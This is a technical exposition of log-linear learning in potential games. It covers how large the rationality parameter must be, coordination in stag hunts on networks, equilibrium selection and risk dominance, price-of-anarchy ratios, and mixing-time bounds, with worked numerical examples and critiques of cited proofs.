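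The limit can also be a poor guide to play at realistic values of β. At θ = 0.49, (1,1) is the only stochastically stable profile, but its potential is 0.02 above that of (0,0). At β = 10 the players are at (1,1) 55% of the time, and reaching 90% requires a β of about 110.

### How large β has to be

Maddux and colleagues bound the β that brings the expected potential within ε of its maximum, for games whose payoffs and potential all lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the game has n action profiles, M of them potential maximizers, and let Δ be the gap between the highest and the second-highest potential. Relative to a maximizer, each of the other n − M profiles has a weight of at most exp(−βΔ). The maximizers' share of the time is therefore at least

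M / (M + (n − M) exp(−βΔ)).

This is at least 1 − ε if

β ≥ (1/Δ) × ln( (n − M)(1 − ε) / (εM) ).

Since Φ lies between 0 and 1, spending that much time at a maximizer keeps the expected potential within ε of the maximum.

Maddux and colleagues also state a version for ε larger than Δ, but their proof does not cover that case, because one step requires every profile within ε of the maximum to be a maximizer. A cruder bound that holds for every ε follows from the free-energy form. The Gibbs distribution maximizes expected potential plus entropy divided by β, so its value is at least that of the uniform distribution over the M maximizers, which is Φmax + (ln M)/β. Its entropy is at most ln n, so its expected potential is at least Φmax − ln(n/M)/β. A β of ln(n/M)/ε is therefore always enough to bring the expected potential within ε of the maximum.

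In the two-player stag hunt, adding 0.3 to the payoffs and to Φ puts them in the required range. With n = 4, M = 1, Δ = 0.4 and ε = 0.05, the bound of Maddux and colleagues on the rationality parameter is 10.1 and the free-energy bound is 27.7, while the exact requirement is about 6.

The bound on β depends on the logarithm of n, the number of profiles, but n grows exponentially with the number of players. With two actions each, ln n is 0.69 times the number of players, so the bound grows linearly with the number of players if Δ stays the same. For 100 players, a gap of 0.1 and ε = 0.05, it is about 720. Choosing a β much higher than necessary weakens the guarantee on convergence time, because the bound that Maddux and colleagues prove on that time grows with exp(4β).

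### Many mediocre profiles against one good one

The number of profiles matters because a single best profile can be much more likely than any other and still be played little of the time. In the network of two groups of four, at β = 1, everybody plays 1 in only 32% of rounds. Each of the eight profiles with exactly one player at 0 is far less likely, but together they account for 27% of rounds, and the other 247 profiles account for the remaining 41%. At β = 2, everybody plays 1 in 89% of rounds.

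The argument behind the bound gives β = 3.7 for a 90% share in this game, but about 2 is enough. The bound is too high because it treats all 255 other profiles as having the second-highest potential, when only six do.

Auletta and colleagues describe a game in which each player stands upstairs or downstairs, and Φ is the number of players upstairs. The partition function is then (1 + exp(β))^N, and each player is upstairs with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β)), independently of the others. With 100 players and β = 3, each player is upstairs 95% of the time, but all 100 are upstairs in only 0.8% of rounds. Getting everyone upstairs in 90% of rounds takes a β of about 6.9 with 100 players and 11.5 with 10,000.

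Whether β = 3 is adequate in this game depends on the goal. The expected potential is 95% of its maximum whatever the number of players, so someone who wants most people upstairs has no problem. The share of time in the exact best profile falls towards zero as the group grows. (Nor does a high potential guarantee a high total payoff.)

### Coordination when everyone has K neighbours

Wang and colleagues study how the network affects the probability of coordination when β is finite. They define coordination as play at the potential maximizer, where everybody plays 1 if θ is below ½ and 0 if θ is above ½.

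On a network, Φ is a sum over links. A link contributes 1 − 2θ if both its ends play 1, −θ if its ends differ, and 0 if both play 0. With θ = 0.3, these values are 0.4, −0.3 and 0, as in the two-player game. Adding a link therefore multiplies the weight of every profile in which both its ends play 1, including the all-1 profile, by exp(0.4β). It lowers the other weights or leaves them unchanged, so the share of the all-1 profile rises. If θ is above ½, the new link leaves the weight of the all-0 profile unchanged and raises no other weight, so the share of all-0 rises instead. Wang and colleagues prove this for any link added to any network.

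The idea applies to regular networks, in which every player has the same number of neighbours, K. If the number of players is even, K can be raised by one by pairing up players who are not yet linked. If it is odd, K must be even, so it goes up by two. Each step raises the probability of coordination, and so does any increase in β.

Next they ask how large β must be for the players to fail to coordinate at most a fraction δ of the time. If m players are at 1, they have at most mK/2 links among themselves, so Φ is at most mK(½ − θ) when θ is below ½. This upper limit is the upstairs game again, with steps of height K(½ − θ) instead of 1. The probability of coordination is therefore at least

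(1 / (1 + exp(−βK|½ − θ|)))^N,

where the absolute value covers θ above ½ as well. Setting this equal to 1 − δ and solving for β gives a value that is sure to be enough, and it falls in proportion to 1/K. For 14 players, θ = 0.3 and a failure rate of 10%, it is 12.2 if everyone has two neighbours and 1.9 if everyone has 13.

The exact requirements are much lower. Summing over all the profiles gives 3.7 for K = 2, where the network is a ring, and 0.54 for K = 13, where everybody has a link to everybody else. The most common failure is a single player who hunts the hare while all the others hunt the stag. This lowers Φ by K(1 − θ) = 0.7K, but in the bound it lowers it by only K(½ − θ) = 0.2K. Since there are N players who might be the odd one out, the required β is roughly

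ln(N/δ) / (K(1 − θ)),

or about 7/K in this example.

Wang and colleagues state as a corollary that the minimum β is proportional to 1/K, but their theorem proves this only for the bound. In the example, the proportionality nearly holds, since K times the exact minimum is 7.3 on the ring and 7.0 on the complete network.

This near-constancy also explains why neighbours help so much. In this game, payoffs add up over neighbours, so a player with 13 neighbours has 6.5 times as much at stake as a player with two. If players earned the average over their neighbours instead, the required β would be 7.3 on the ring and 7.0 on the complete network, so extra links would make almost no difference. A designer who uses connectivity to make up for low rationality should therefore check that additional neighbours increase what each player has at stake. Noise on the links can reduce the benefit of connectivity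 because it can act like a lower β.

The advantage in potential of all-1 over all-0 also grows with the number of linked players. In the two-player game with θ = 0.49, this advantage is 0.02, and 90% coordination requires a β of about 110. With 14 players who all have links to one another, the advantage is 1.82, and a β of about 1.2 is enough.

### Where to put a limited number of links

If the number of links is limited, Wang and colleagues recommend spreading them as evenly as possible. The potential of the all-1 profile is (1 − 2θ) times the number of links, so the arrangement of the links affects only Z, and the best network is the one with the smallest Z.

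For small β, they expand Z in powers of β. The mean of Φ over all profiles depends only on the number of links, so the first difference between networks comes from the variance of Φ, which is

(number of links)/16 + (¼ − θ/2)² × (sum of the squared neighbour counts).

With a fixed number of links, the sum of squares is smallest when the players' numbers of neighbours differ by at most one. A regular network, in which every player has the same number of neighbours, is therefore best when β is small enough.

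Suppose five players are connected by four links. In a star, one player has four neighbours and the others have one each, so the squares of the players' neighbour counts sum to 20. In a line they sum to 14. With θ = 0.3 and β = 2, all five players hunt the stag 42% of the time on the line and 38% of the time on the star. A player with one neighbour gives up only 0.7 by hunting the hare when everyone else hunts the stag, and the star has four such players while the line has two.

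The evidence is weaker for larger β. For every β, Wang and colleagues prove a lower bound on the probability of coordination. This bound is highest for regular networks, but a network with a lower bound could still coordinate more often. They leave open whether regular networks are optimal at every β. In their computations with 14 players and 42 links, the regular network coordinated more often than every irregular network they generated at random.

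They also state that regular networks are best at every β once the number of players is large enough, provided that no player has too large a share of the links. They note in their proof that the potential of a randomly chosen profile is then approximately normal, and they compute Z as if it were exactly normal. This works if β is small. At a fixed β in a large network, though, Z comes mostly from rare profiles whose potential is far in the upper tail, where the normal approximation is poor.

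In the ring of 14 players with θ = 0.3 and β = 3, the bell curve approximation makes Z about 21 times too small. It gives a "probability" of about 15 that everybody plays 1, while the true value is 0.75. Rings satisfy the conditions of the theorem, and the error grows with the number of players. The proof therefore supports the recommendation for small β, but for larger β the recommendation rests mainly on the computations and on the argument about poorly connected players.

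### Links of different strength

Wang, Anubi and Vasconcelos (2025), in *Optimal Teaming for Coordination with Bounded Rationality via Convex Optimization*, let the designer choose a weight between 0 and 1 for each link, which multiplies the payoffs earned on it. The designer minimizes 1/μ(a*) plus a penalty on the total weight, where a* is the potential maximizer. The difficulty per link is θ/N in their notation, so the all-0 profile is the maximizer when θ is above N/2.

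The problem is convex, so every local optimum is global. This is because Φ is linear in the weights, and 1/μ(a*) is a sum of terms exp(β(Φ(a) − Φ(a*))), each convex in the weights. Convexity also implies that equal weights are optimal when the designer may link any pair of players. Relabelling the players in an optimal set of weights gives another set that is equally good, and by convexity the average over all relabellings is at least as good. All links have equal weight in that average.

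This argument fails if some links are impossible. For five players on a line, with β = 1, θ = 3 and a penalty of 5 per unit of weight, the best weights are 0.536 on the two end links and 0.506 on the two middle ones. The penalty is too high to justify strong links, and the players coordinate only about 6% of the time, compared with 3% if they chose at random.

If the designer can link any pair of players, the optimal weight falls as β rises. This has been proved for large β and θ above N/2, and computations for 20 players show the same decline. Since the weights scale the payoffs, a higher β lets the designer achieve the same coordination with weaker, cheaper links.

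## Which equilibrium is selected, and whether it is the best one

If the difficulty of the stag hunt rises from 0.3 to 0.7, log-linear learning leads two players to the equilibrium they both like less. Each player still gets a higher payoff from hunting the stag together (0.3) than from hunting hares (0), but the potential is now higher at (0,0), where both hunt hares.

| Actions | Payoffs | Total payoff | Potential Φ | Share of time at β = 10 |
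|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 1.8% |
| (1,0) | −0.7, 0 | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.09% |
| (0,1) | 0, −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.09% |
| (0,0) | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 98.0% |

The reason is that Φ leaves out what a player's choice does for the other player. Someone who joins a stag hunt gains 1 − θ and also hands the partner 1, but only the player's own gain affects the choice. Φ therefore counts each joint hunt once, while the total payoff counts it twice:

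Φ = a₁a₂ − θ(a₁ + a₂), total payoff = 2a₁a₂ − θ(a₁ + a₂).

The total payoff is higher when both players hunt the stag, (1,1), than when both hunt hares, (0,0), whenever the difficulty θ is below 1. The potential Φ is higher at (1,1) only when θ is below ½. When θ is between ½ and 1, long-run play therefore favours hares, although both players would be better off hunting the stag.

Extra links make this worse. If 14 players are all linked to one another and θ is 0.7, each earns 3.9 when everybody hunts the stag. That profile has a potential of −36.4, so even at β = 1 it is about 16 orders of magnitude less likely than everybody hunting hares. When θ is above ½, the gain in coordination that Wang and colleagues prove for added links therefore makes players settle more reliably on the worse equilibrium.

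In the stag hunt, the equilibrium that everybody prefers also has the highest total payoff. In the game with actions A and B from Maddux and colleagues, no equilibrium is everybody's favourite, and in some games the profile with the highest total payoff is not an equilibrium. Suppose each of two players can pay 1 to give the other 3. If both pay, each ends up with 2. But paying always costs the payer 1, so Φ is minus the number of payers, and the only equilibrium is the one where nobody pays. The average total payoff is 2 when the players choose at random (β = 0) and falls towards 0 as β rises.

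### Risk dominance

In a symmetric two-action coordination game, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one where a player loses more by deviating alone. Its action is also the better choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to take either action. The payoff-dominant equilibrium gives both players a higher payoff than the other equilibrium does. In the stag hunt, a player loses 1 − θ by leaving (1,1) and θ by leaving (0,0), so (1,1), where both hunt the stag, is risk-dominant if θ is below ½. It is payoff-dominant for every θ between 0 and 1.

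The potential maximizer is the risk-dominant equilibrium, and two moves are enough to prove it. Start at (0,0) and let player 1 switch to 1, then player 2. Player 1 gives up the loss from leaving (0,0) alone. Player 2 gains exactly what it would lose by leaving (1,1) alone. Φ changes by the sum of the two movers' gains, so

Φ(1,1) − Φ(0,0) = (loss from leaving (1,1)) − (loss from leaving (0,0)).

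In *Population Games*, Blume shows that log-linear learning favours the risk-dominant equilibrium on every network as the noise vanishes. More generally, if the two-player game's potential is highest when both players choose action t, learning favours everyone choosing t on any network. The network matters when players want to differ from their neighbours. On a star, the potential is highest when all the outer players match each other and differ from the centre. On a triangle, no profile lets every player differ from both neighbours, and the six non-unanimous profiles tie for the highest potential.

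The losses depend on what players earn when they fail to coordinate, so these payoffs can determine which equilibrium is selected. At θ = 0.3, log-linear learning favours the stag. If a hare hunter's payoff when the partner hunts the stag is changed to 0.5, the payoffs at both equilibria stay the same, but a player now loses only 0.2 by leaving (1,1), compared with 0.3 by leaving (0,0). Long-run play therefore moves to the hare.

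If the two players have different payoffs, risk dominance is usually defined by multiplying each player's loss from unilaterally leaving an equilibrium. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant, and if the game has an exact potential Φ, it also has the higher Φ. In the game with actions A and B, players 1 and 2 lose 10 and 4 by leaving (A,A), and 2 and 8 by leaving (B,B). The products are 40 and 16, and Φ is 4 at (A,A) and 2 at (B,B). The two criteria always agree because the difference in Φ equals player 1's loss at the first equilibrium minus player 2's loss at the second (10 − 8), and also player 2's loss at the first minus player 1's loss at the second (4 − 2). If the first equilibrium has the higher Φ, both differences are positive, so its product is larger.

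### Plain best responses in random order

Players can reach the risk-dominant equilibrium without making any mistakes. In the grid example from Blume, where players revise in random order and always choose a best response, two adjacent players at 1 convert everybody if θ is below ¼, and two adjacent hare hunters do so if θ is above ¾. At θ = 0.7, a player needs two neighbours who hunt hares before the hare is the best response. A group of hare hunters then grows only until it fills out a rectangle, and play can stop with several such rectangles among stag hunters.

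Blume's main theorem is that larger neighbourhoods remove this obstacle. For any θ above ½, if neighbourhoods are large enough, some finite group of hare hunters spreads through a population of any size. For example, if players respond to everybody within a distance of five, a disk of 636 hare hunters takes over any area when θ is above 0.58. If everybody interacts with everybody, hare hunting takes over only if more than a share 1 − θ of the whole population hunts hare at the start, which is 30% at θ = 0.7.

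This is a weaker kind of selection than in log-linear learning, because it still depends on the starting profile. If no one hunts hare at the start, everyone hunts stag forever. The random order of revisions matters less than it may seem. Blume notes that if the initial group of hare hunters cannot shrink, play ends in the same pattern whatever the order. Hare hunting spreads because starting choices differ from place to place, so that somewhere there is a large enough group of hare hunters.

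### When a potential maximizer deserves the name "efficient"

Maddux and colleagues call a potential maximizer an efficient Nash equilibrium, and they justify the name for games in which social welfare rises and falls with the potential. The simplest case is a game where all players receive the same payoff, because that payoff is itself a potential. Their other example is a coverage problem, in which players choose locations and each player's payoff is the coverage they add. An engineer who sets the payoffs can often choose them so that welfare rises and falls with the potential.

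They still call potential-maximizing equilibria "efficient" in a convergence theorem that requires at least four actions per player but assumes nothing about welfare. By that definition, the "efficient" equilibrium of the stag hunt with θ = 0.7 gives both players nothing, although they could have earned 0.3 each.

Φ cannot track welfare in general, because payoffs can change without changing Φ. For example, suppose each player in the earlier game with actions A and B gets a bonus of 10 whenever the *other* plays B. The bonus doesn't depend on the player's own action, so it changes neither Φ nor the choice probabilities, and long-run play still favours (A,A). But (A,A) gives the players 5 and 2, while (B,B) now gives them 11 and 14. Without the bonus, (A,A) had the highest total payoff. Any rule that uses only the differences in each player's payoff between their own actions produces the same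 play in both games, so it cannot lead to the highest total in both.

### Average welfare in the long run

Auletta and colleagues measure how well players do by the expected sum of their payoffs under the stationary distribution. Unlike the payoff at an equilibrium, this has one value at every β, and it includes what mistakes cost. For the two-player stag hunt it is

[2(1 − θ) exp(β(1 − 2θ)) − 2θ exp(−βθ)] / [1 + exp(β(1 − 2θ)) + 2 exp(−βθ)].

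| β | Average total payoff, θ = 0.3 | Average total payoff, θ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| 1 | 0.41 | −0.11 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.033 |
| 10 | 1.37 | 0.0095 |
| 20 | 1.40 | 0.0002 |
| Best possible | 1.4 | 0.6 |

They prove that in two-player coordination games whose equilibria have different payoffs, this average exceeds the total payoff at the worst equilibrium once β is large enough. At θ = 0.7 that happens from β = 2.8. The average stays low, however. It peaks at about 0.033 near β = 5, a twentieth of the most the players could get, and then falls back towards zero as the players become more rational.

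Their three-player congestion game gives a better result. Each player has one facility of type g and one of type h. A player uses either its own two facilities or the next player's g and both of the other players' h. The cost of using a facility equals its number of users. If all players use their own facilities, each has a cost of 2, and the total of 6 is the lowest possible. If all players choose the other option, each has a cost of 5, for a total of 15, and this is also an equilibrium. No linear congestion game with three or more players has a higher ratio of total cost in its worst equilibrium to the lowest possible total cost.

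Log-linear learning does much better than this ratio suggests. The potential is −6 when everybody uses their own facilities, −10 when one player deviates, and −12 when two or three do. The average total cost is therefore

(6 + 39 exp(−4β) + 63 exp(−6β)) / (1 + 3 exp(−4β) + 4 exp(−6β)),

which is 13.5 at β = 0, 9.0 at β = 0.5 and 6.5 at β = 1. Even players who choose at random beat the worst equilibrium. But this game is unusually kind to noisy play. In the bad equilibrium, each player would pay 5 whichever option it chose, so a revising player leaves half the time. In the stag hunt with θ = 0.7, the bad equilibrium is also the one that is harder to leave.

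Common payoffs don't guarantee good average welfare at a moderate β either. In another of their games, every player loses 1 if anybody chooses action 1. The only good profile maximizes the potential, but there are 2ⁿ − 1 bad ones. With 20 players and β = 10, somebody is choosing action 1 in 98% of periods, and lowering this to 50% takes a β of 13.9.

Auletta and colleagues study games in which two players need to choose different actions, such as two drivers who both want a single parking space. They find that log-linear learning gives a lower average total payoff than an equilibrium at every β. But it gives both players the same average payoff, whereas each equilibrium permanently favours one of them. If β is large enough, each player's average payoff is higher than what the disadvantaged player gets in an equilibrium.

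### The price of anarchy under noisy play

Computer scientists usually express such losses as ratios. The price of anarchy is the social cost of the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the lowest possible cost, and the price of stability is the same ratio for the best equilibrium. Arash Asadpour and Amin Saberi (2009) replaced the worst equilibrium with the worst potential maximizer, because noisy play tends to end up there, and called the result the inefficiency ratio of stable equilibria. According to *Improving the H_k-Bound on the Price of Stability* (2012), Kawase and Makino call the same ratio the potential-optimal price of anarchy.

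A standard test case is load balancing. Each player places a job on one of m identical machines and wants that machine's total load to be low, while the social cost is the load of the fullest machine. The potential is minus half the sum of the squared loads. Suppose eight jobs of sizes 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 7 go on four machines. One assignment gives loads of 7, 9, 9 and 9, and another gives 10, 8, 8 and 8. Both have a sum of squares of 292, the lowest possible, so both maximize the potential, but the social cost is 11% higher in the second.

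This example belongs to a family in *Tighter Bounds on the Inefficiency Ratio of Stable Equilibria* (Mamageishvili and Penna, 2015) whose ratio approaches 7/6 as the number of machines grows. The paper also proves that the ratio never exceeds 4/3 in any load balancing game. The earlier lower and upper bounds on the worst-case ratio were 19/18 and 3/2. The worst Nash equilibrium can be nearly twice as bad as the optimum, so potential maximizers have a clearly better worst-case guarantee than Nash equilibria in general.

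Penna (2015), in *The price of anarchy and stability in general noisy best-response dynamics*, gives a ratio of 1 for the *best* potential maximizer, which would mean that at least one maximizer is always optimal. Shrinking the largest job in the example from 7 to 6.9 shows that this is wrong. Loads of 9.9, 8, 8 and 8 then have a sum of squares of 290.01. Any allocation with a maximum load below 9.9 must put the 6.9 job on a machine by itself, so the other three machines share a load of 27 and the sum of squares is at least 290.61. Every potential maximizer therefore has a maximum load of at least 9.9, although 9 is possible. The same change works for the rest of the family, so even the best potential maximizer can have a maximum load almost 7/6 times the optimum.

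These ratios also do not carry over directly to log-linear learning. Moving a job of size w changes the potential Φ by w times the change in that job's payoff, so with unequal jobs the potential is not exact. Large jobs therefore respond to Φ as if they had a lower β than small ones, and the Gibbs formula does not apply. It does apply if all jobs have the same size or if each job's payoff is multiplied by its size.

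Penna mainly asks what happens if any group of players may revise at the same time. The table compares the load of the fullest machine with the optimum, in the worst case over all load balancing games.

| | Nash equilibria | Potential maximizers | Long-run play at vanishing noise, any group may revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst outcome | 2(1 − 1/(m+1)) | between 7/6 and 4/3 | m |
| Best outcome | 1 | between 7/6 and 4/3 | 2(1 − 1/(m+1)) |

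The proof for the worst outcome uses identical jobs, so the problem with unequal sizes does not arise. Suppose there is one job too few to load all machines equally. All the jobs on a fuller machine can jump to the emptiest one together, because each expects to be no worse off there. The machine they left is now empty, so at the next revision every job can jump to it. All jobs are then on one machine, and none has made a mistake. From there, they can spread out into any allocation in the same way, so every allocation is stochastically stable, including the worst. If one job revises at a time, log-linear learning favours the balanced allocations, which are optimal.

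Simultaneous revision does no such harm when players gain by choosing the same thing. Suppose n players each choose one of several links and split its cost with its other users. If one link costs 1 and another costs n, it is an equilibrium for everybody to use the expensive link, because each player pays 1 and would also pay 1 alone on the cheap link. The price of anarchy is therefore n. Penna proves that if one link is cheaper than all the others, the only stochastically stable profile is the one where everybody uses that link, even if any group of players may revise at once.

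The guarantee fails on general networks, where players start from different places. Penna gives an example with a price of anarchy of 4/3 in which noisy play with group revisions can end up at 5/3 of the optimal cost. Potential maximizers are not always close to the optimum either. Kawase and Makino studied networks where k players share a destination and at least one player starts from every node. They showed that the worst-case ratio of a potential maximizer's cost to the optimal cost grows at most like the square root of log k and at least like the square root of log log k, so it is unbounded but grows extremely slowly.

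### Attitude to risk

In the two-player game, a revising player knows what the other is doing, so there is no risk. Risk appears if players meet at random. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, study a population whose members know the share x of people who take each action but not whom they will meet. A player values an action at

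(1/r) ln E[exp(r × payoff)],

where E is the average over possible partners. For small r this is roughly the average payoff plus r/2 times its variance. A positive r therefore describes players who like risk, a negative r players who avoid it, and r = 0 players who care only about the average. The players then choose by the logit rule, using these values as payoffs.

The paper writes β for r. This β measures attitude to risk and is unrelated to the rationality parameter, which the paper writes as 1/η. Confusing the two would give the wrong prediction, because in the two-player stag hunt with θ = 0.7, raising the rationality parameter from 1 to 10 raises the share of time at (0,0) from 38% to 98%, whereas a high enough r moves a population to the stag.

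To see why, suppose everybody hunts hares. For the population to reach the stag equilibrium, enough players must switch while hares are still the better choice. Each such switch becomes exponentially rarer as the noise vanishes, at a rate equal to the gap in value. The way back has a cost of the same kind. Mohammadi and colleagues compare the two costs and find that in a large population, the stag wins if its advantage in value, averaged over all x from 0 to 1, is positive. In the stag hunt this average is

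1/(1 − exp(−r)) − 1/r − θ.

As r goes to 0, the average becomes ½ − θ, so players who don't care about risk end up at the risk-dominant equilibrium. At θ = 0.7, the average turns positive at r = 2.67. Players with this r like risk so much that they value an even chance of 0.3 or −0.7, which loses 0.2 on average, as much as a sure gain of about 0.07. At θ = 0.3, by symmetry, players hunt hares if r is below −2.67.

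They prove that such a cutoff exists in every symmetric two-action coordination game where one equilibrium has the higher payoff and the other uses the action with the better worst case. As noise vanishes, long-run play concentrates on the higher-payoff equilibrium above the cutoff and on the safer one below it. If one equilibrium has both advantages, it is selected whatever the attitude to risk. This never happens in the stag hunt with θ between 0 and 1, because a lone stag hunter always does worse than a hare hunter.

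The population size needed for these results can grow without limit as r approaches the cutoff. If two populations with different payoffs play each other, the theorem for logit choice covers only equilibria that have both advantages, and Mohammadi and colleagues leave the other cases open.

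## How long convergence takes in general

Even if log-linear learning favours a good equilibrium in the long run, play may take a long time to get there. Players leave a bad equilibrium only by making a mistake, and a high β makes mistakes rare. Raising β therefore improves the final distribution but slows convergence to it.

Suppose both players in the two-player stag hunt with θ = 0.3 are hunting hares, which is state (0,0). A revising player tries the stag with probability 1/(1 + exp(0.3β)), because switching lowers its payoff by 0.3. About half of these attempts fail because the same player is drawn again in the next round and returns to the hare. Reaching (1,1), where both hunt the stag, therefore takes an average of about two attempts. At β = 10, an attempt occurs about every 21 rounds, and the expected time to reach (1,1) is 43 rounds. At β = 50, an attempt occurs about every 3.3 million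 rounds, and the expected time is 6.5 million rounds. For β ≥ 10, the expected time is very close to 2exp(0.3β) + 3.

The table shows how likely two players who start at (0,0) are to be at (1,1) after a given number of rounds.

| β | After 100 rounds | After 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 84% | 84% |
| 8 | 94% | 95% |
| 10 | 89% | 98% |
| 20 | 12% | 99.97% |
| 50 | 0.0015% | 0.15% |

With 100 rounds to play, the best β is about 8. With 10,000 rounds, β = 20 does best of the values in the table, while at β = 50 the players still hunt hares almost every time. β = 50 gives the highest long-run share of time at (1,1), but the players would need millions of rounds to benefit from it.

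### Mixing time

The mixing time measures how long play takes to forget where it started. Let P^t(x, a) be the probability that play is at profile a after t rounds if it started at x, and let μ be the stationary distribution. The distance from stationarity after t rounds is

d(t) = max_x ½ Σ_a |P^t(x, a) − μ(a)|,

and the mixing time t_mix(ε) is the smallest t for which d(t) ≤ ε. The half-sum, called total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of profiles. The maximum over x means that the guarantee covers the worst starting profile.

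ε is usually set to ¼. In the stag hunt at β = 10, the long-run share of (1,1) is 98%, so once the mixing time has passed, play is at (1,1) with probability at least 73%, wherever it started. Getting within 1% of the stationary distribution takes at most seven times as long as getting within ¼.

Most earlier work studied the expected time to reach a particular profile, which differs from the mixing time. In the stag hunt at β = 1, the mixing time is 2 rounds, but players starting at (0,0) take 7.4 rounds on average to reach (1,1). The stationary distribution is so spread out at this β that the distribution of play gets close to it before most pairs have hunted a stag together.

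### An upper bound for every potential game

Auletta and colleagues prove that in a potential game with n players and at most m actions each,

t_mix(ε) ≤ 2mn × exp(βΔΦ) × (log(1/ε) + βΔΦ + n log m),

where ΔΦ is the highest potential minus the lowest. (The sign of Φ changes within their paper. Here, players always climb towards higher Φ.)

The proof compares log-linear learning with completely random play, using the relaxation time 1/(1 − λ), where λ is the second-largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix. The relaxation time is roughly the number of rounds it takes for the slowest-fading effect of the starting profile to shrink by a factor of e.

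At β = 0, the relaxation time is at most n. Two copies of the game can start from different profiles and, in each round, select the same player and give that player the same random action. After a player's first revision, that player always plays the same action in both copies. Each round therefore removes, on average, a fraction 1/n of the remaining differences, which gives the bound.

The next step replaces each move of the random chain with one or two moves of log-linear learning. A player's jump from one poor action to another is common at β = 0 but extremely rare at high β, so the proof routes it through the player's best response. Log-linear learning moves to a best response with probability at least 1/(mn) per round, so this route avoids the rarest transitions.

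Log-linear learning can still be slower than random play for two reasons. The moves on these routes may start or end at a profile that has very low probability under the Gibbs distribution, with a weight as low as exp(βΦmin), and the distribution may concentrate on profiles with weights as high as exp(βΦmax). A standard comparison theorem multiplies the two effects. The partition function Z cancels, and the relaxation time is at most 2mn × exp(βΔΦ).

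The mixing time is at most the relaxation time times log(1/(ε μ_min)), where μ_min is the probability of the least likely profile. That probability is at least exp(−βΔΦ)/mⁿ, which gives the last factor of the bound.

### A game that needs nearly this long

For a lower bound, Auletta and colleagues look for a bottleneck. Take a set R of profiles that has at most half of the long-run probability, and let B be the probability that play leaves R in the next round, given that it is in R in the long run. Then

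t_mix(ε) ≥ (1 − 2ε) / (2B),

because play that starts in a set that is hard to leave cannot quickly spread its probability over the rest.

If Φ is L at two unanimous profiles and 0 everywhere else, play can get trapped at either one, and the convergence time grows like exp(βL). But a single move causes the whole drop in Φ, so this example doesn't show whether the time depends on the range of Φ or only on the largest change one player can cause. To settle this, Auletta and colleagues construct a potential that falls in many small steps.

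For ten players, one version is Φ = |w − 5|, where w is the number of players at 1. The potential is 5 when everybody agrees and 0 when the group splits evenly, and no single switch changes it by more than 1. To get from all-0 to all-1, play must cross the even split. Let R be the profiles with fewer than five players at 1. Under the stationary distribution, R has probability at least exp(5β)/Z. Play can leave R only from the 210 profiles with exactly four players at 1, so the probability that it leaves in a given round is at most 210/Z. The mixing time is therefore at least exp(5β)/840, which is 3,900 rounds at β = 3 and 86 million at β = 5. This shows that the exponent of the upper bound is right in the worst case, and that small steps do not help if players must take many of them downhill in a row.

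### The barrier matters, not the range

The upper bound can still be far above the exact mixing time of a particular game. In the two-player stag hunt with θ = 0.3, Φ runs from −0.3 to 0.4, so ΔΦ is 0.7. The table compares the two for ε = ¼.

| β | Mixing time (rounds) | General upper bound (rounds) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 56 |
| 5 | 12 | 1,700 |
| 10 | 57 | 86,000 |
| 20 | 1,121 | 160 million |
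| 50 | 9.1 million | 480 quadrillion |

The true convergence time grows like exp(0.3β), while the bound grows like exp(0.7β). Players who start at (0,0) only have to accept a loss of 0.3 to leave. Leaving (1,1) requires a loss of 0.7, but play doesn't need to leave (1,1) to reach a distribution that puts nearly all its probability there.

The quantity that counts is the barrier. Take two profiles x and y, where y has at least as high a potential as x. Among all routes from x to y that change one player's action at a time, choose the one that falls least below Φ(x). The barrier of the game, ζ, is this unavoidable drop for the worst pair x and y. Auletta and colleagues prove that if ζ is positive, the mixing time is

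exp(βζ(1 ± o(1))),

where o(1) stands for a correction that vanishes as β grows. The proof again routes moves through best responses, but it now picks the routes with the smallest drop. It pays for this with a factor of m^(2n+1) in the bound on the relaxation time, so the result describes what happens at high β and gives poor numbers for large groups at moderate β.

In the network of two groups of four players, the barrier is much smaller than the range of the potential. The potential runs from −2.1 to 5.2, a range of 7.3. If everybody plays 0, a player with three neighbours must first lose 0.9 by switching to 1. A second member of the group then gains 0.1 by switching too, and the rest gain more. From a split profile, the player with the outside link loses 0.2 by switching, and the others in its group then gain by following. The barrier of the game is therefore 0.9. At β = 2, the general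 bound is 1.5 billion rounds, mostly because of the factor exp(7.3β), which is 2.2 million. By comparison, exp(0.9β) is only 6.

For two-player coordination games, an earlier paper by Auletta and colleagues gives much tighter bounds. If p and q are the probabilities that a revising player makes a mistake at each of the two equilibria, the mixing time is between log(1/(2ε))/(p + q) and log(4/ε²)/(p + q). At β = 10 in the stag hunt, these bounds are 14 and 86 rounds. The larger of p and q makes up most of the sum, so the mixing time depends mainly on the equilibrium that is easier to leave.

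*Path to Stochastic Stability* (2018) describes play before it reaches stationarity by grouping profiles into cycles, which are sets that play wanders within before it escapes. Each cycle has an exit height H, and the time to escape is of order exp(βH). A second, smaller height determines how long play takes to visit every profile in the cycle. Play can therefore look settled for a long time, with stable frequencies for all the profiles it visits, and still be far from the long-run distribution of the whole game.

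### Games without a barrier

Convergence can be fast even at high β. Suppose each player stands upstairs or downstairs and Φ counts the players upstairs, so nobody's choice depends on anyone else's. Two copies of the game that use the same random draws match once every player has been picked at least once. With 100 players, this takes about 520 rounds on average at every β, whereas the general bound includes a factor of exp(100β).

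The three-player congestion game from the previous section also mixes in a number of rounds that does not grow with β. Whatever the others do, a revising player picks its good option with probability at least one half. Two coupled copies of the process therefore meet at the good equilibrium within three rounds with probability at least 1/36, and if they do not, the same bound applies to the next three rounds.

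For other games, a small enough β guarantees speed. Auletta and colleagues prove that the mixing time is of order n log n, about the time the draw needs to reach everybody, if

β ≤ c / (n × δΦ) for some constant c below 1,

where δΦ is the largest change in Φ that one player can cause. The proof takes two copies that differ in one player's action. With probability 1/n, the draw picks that player and the copies become identical. Otherwise it picks somebody else, who may now act differently in the two copies, but at so low a β this is too unlikely to undo the progress.

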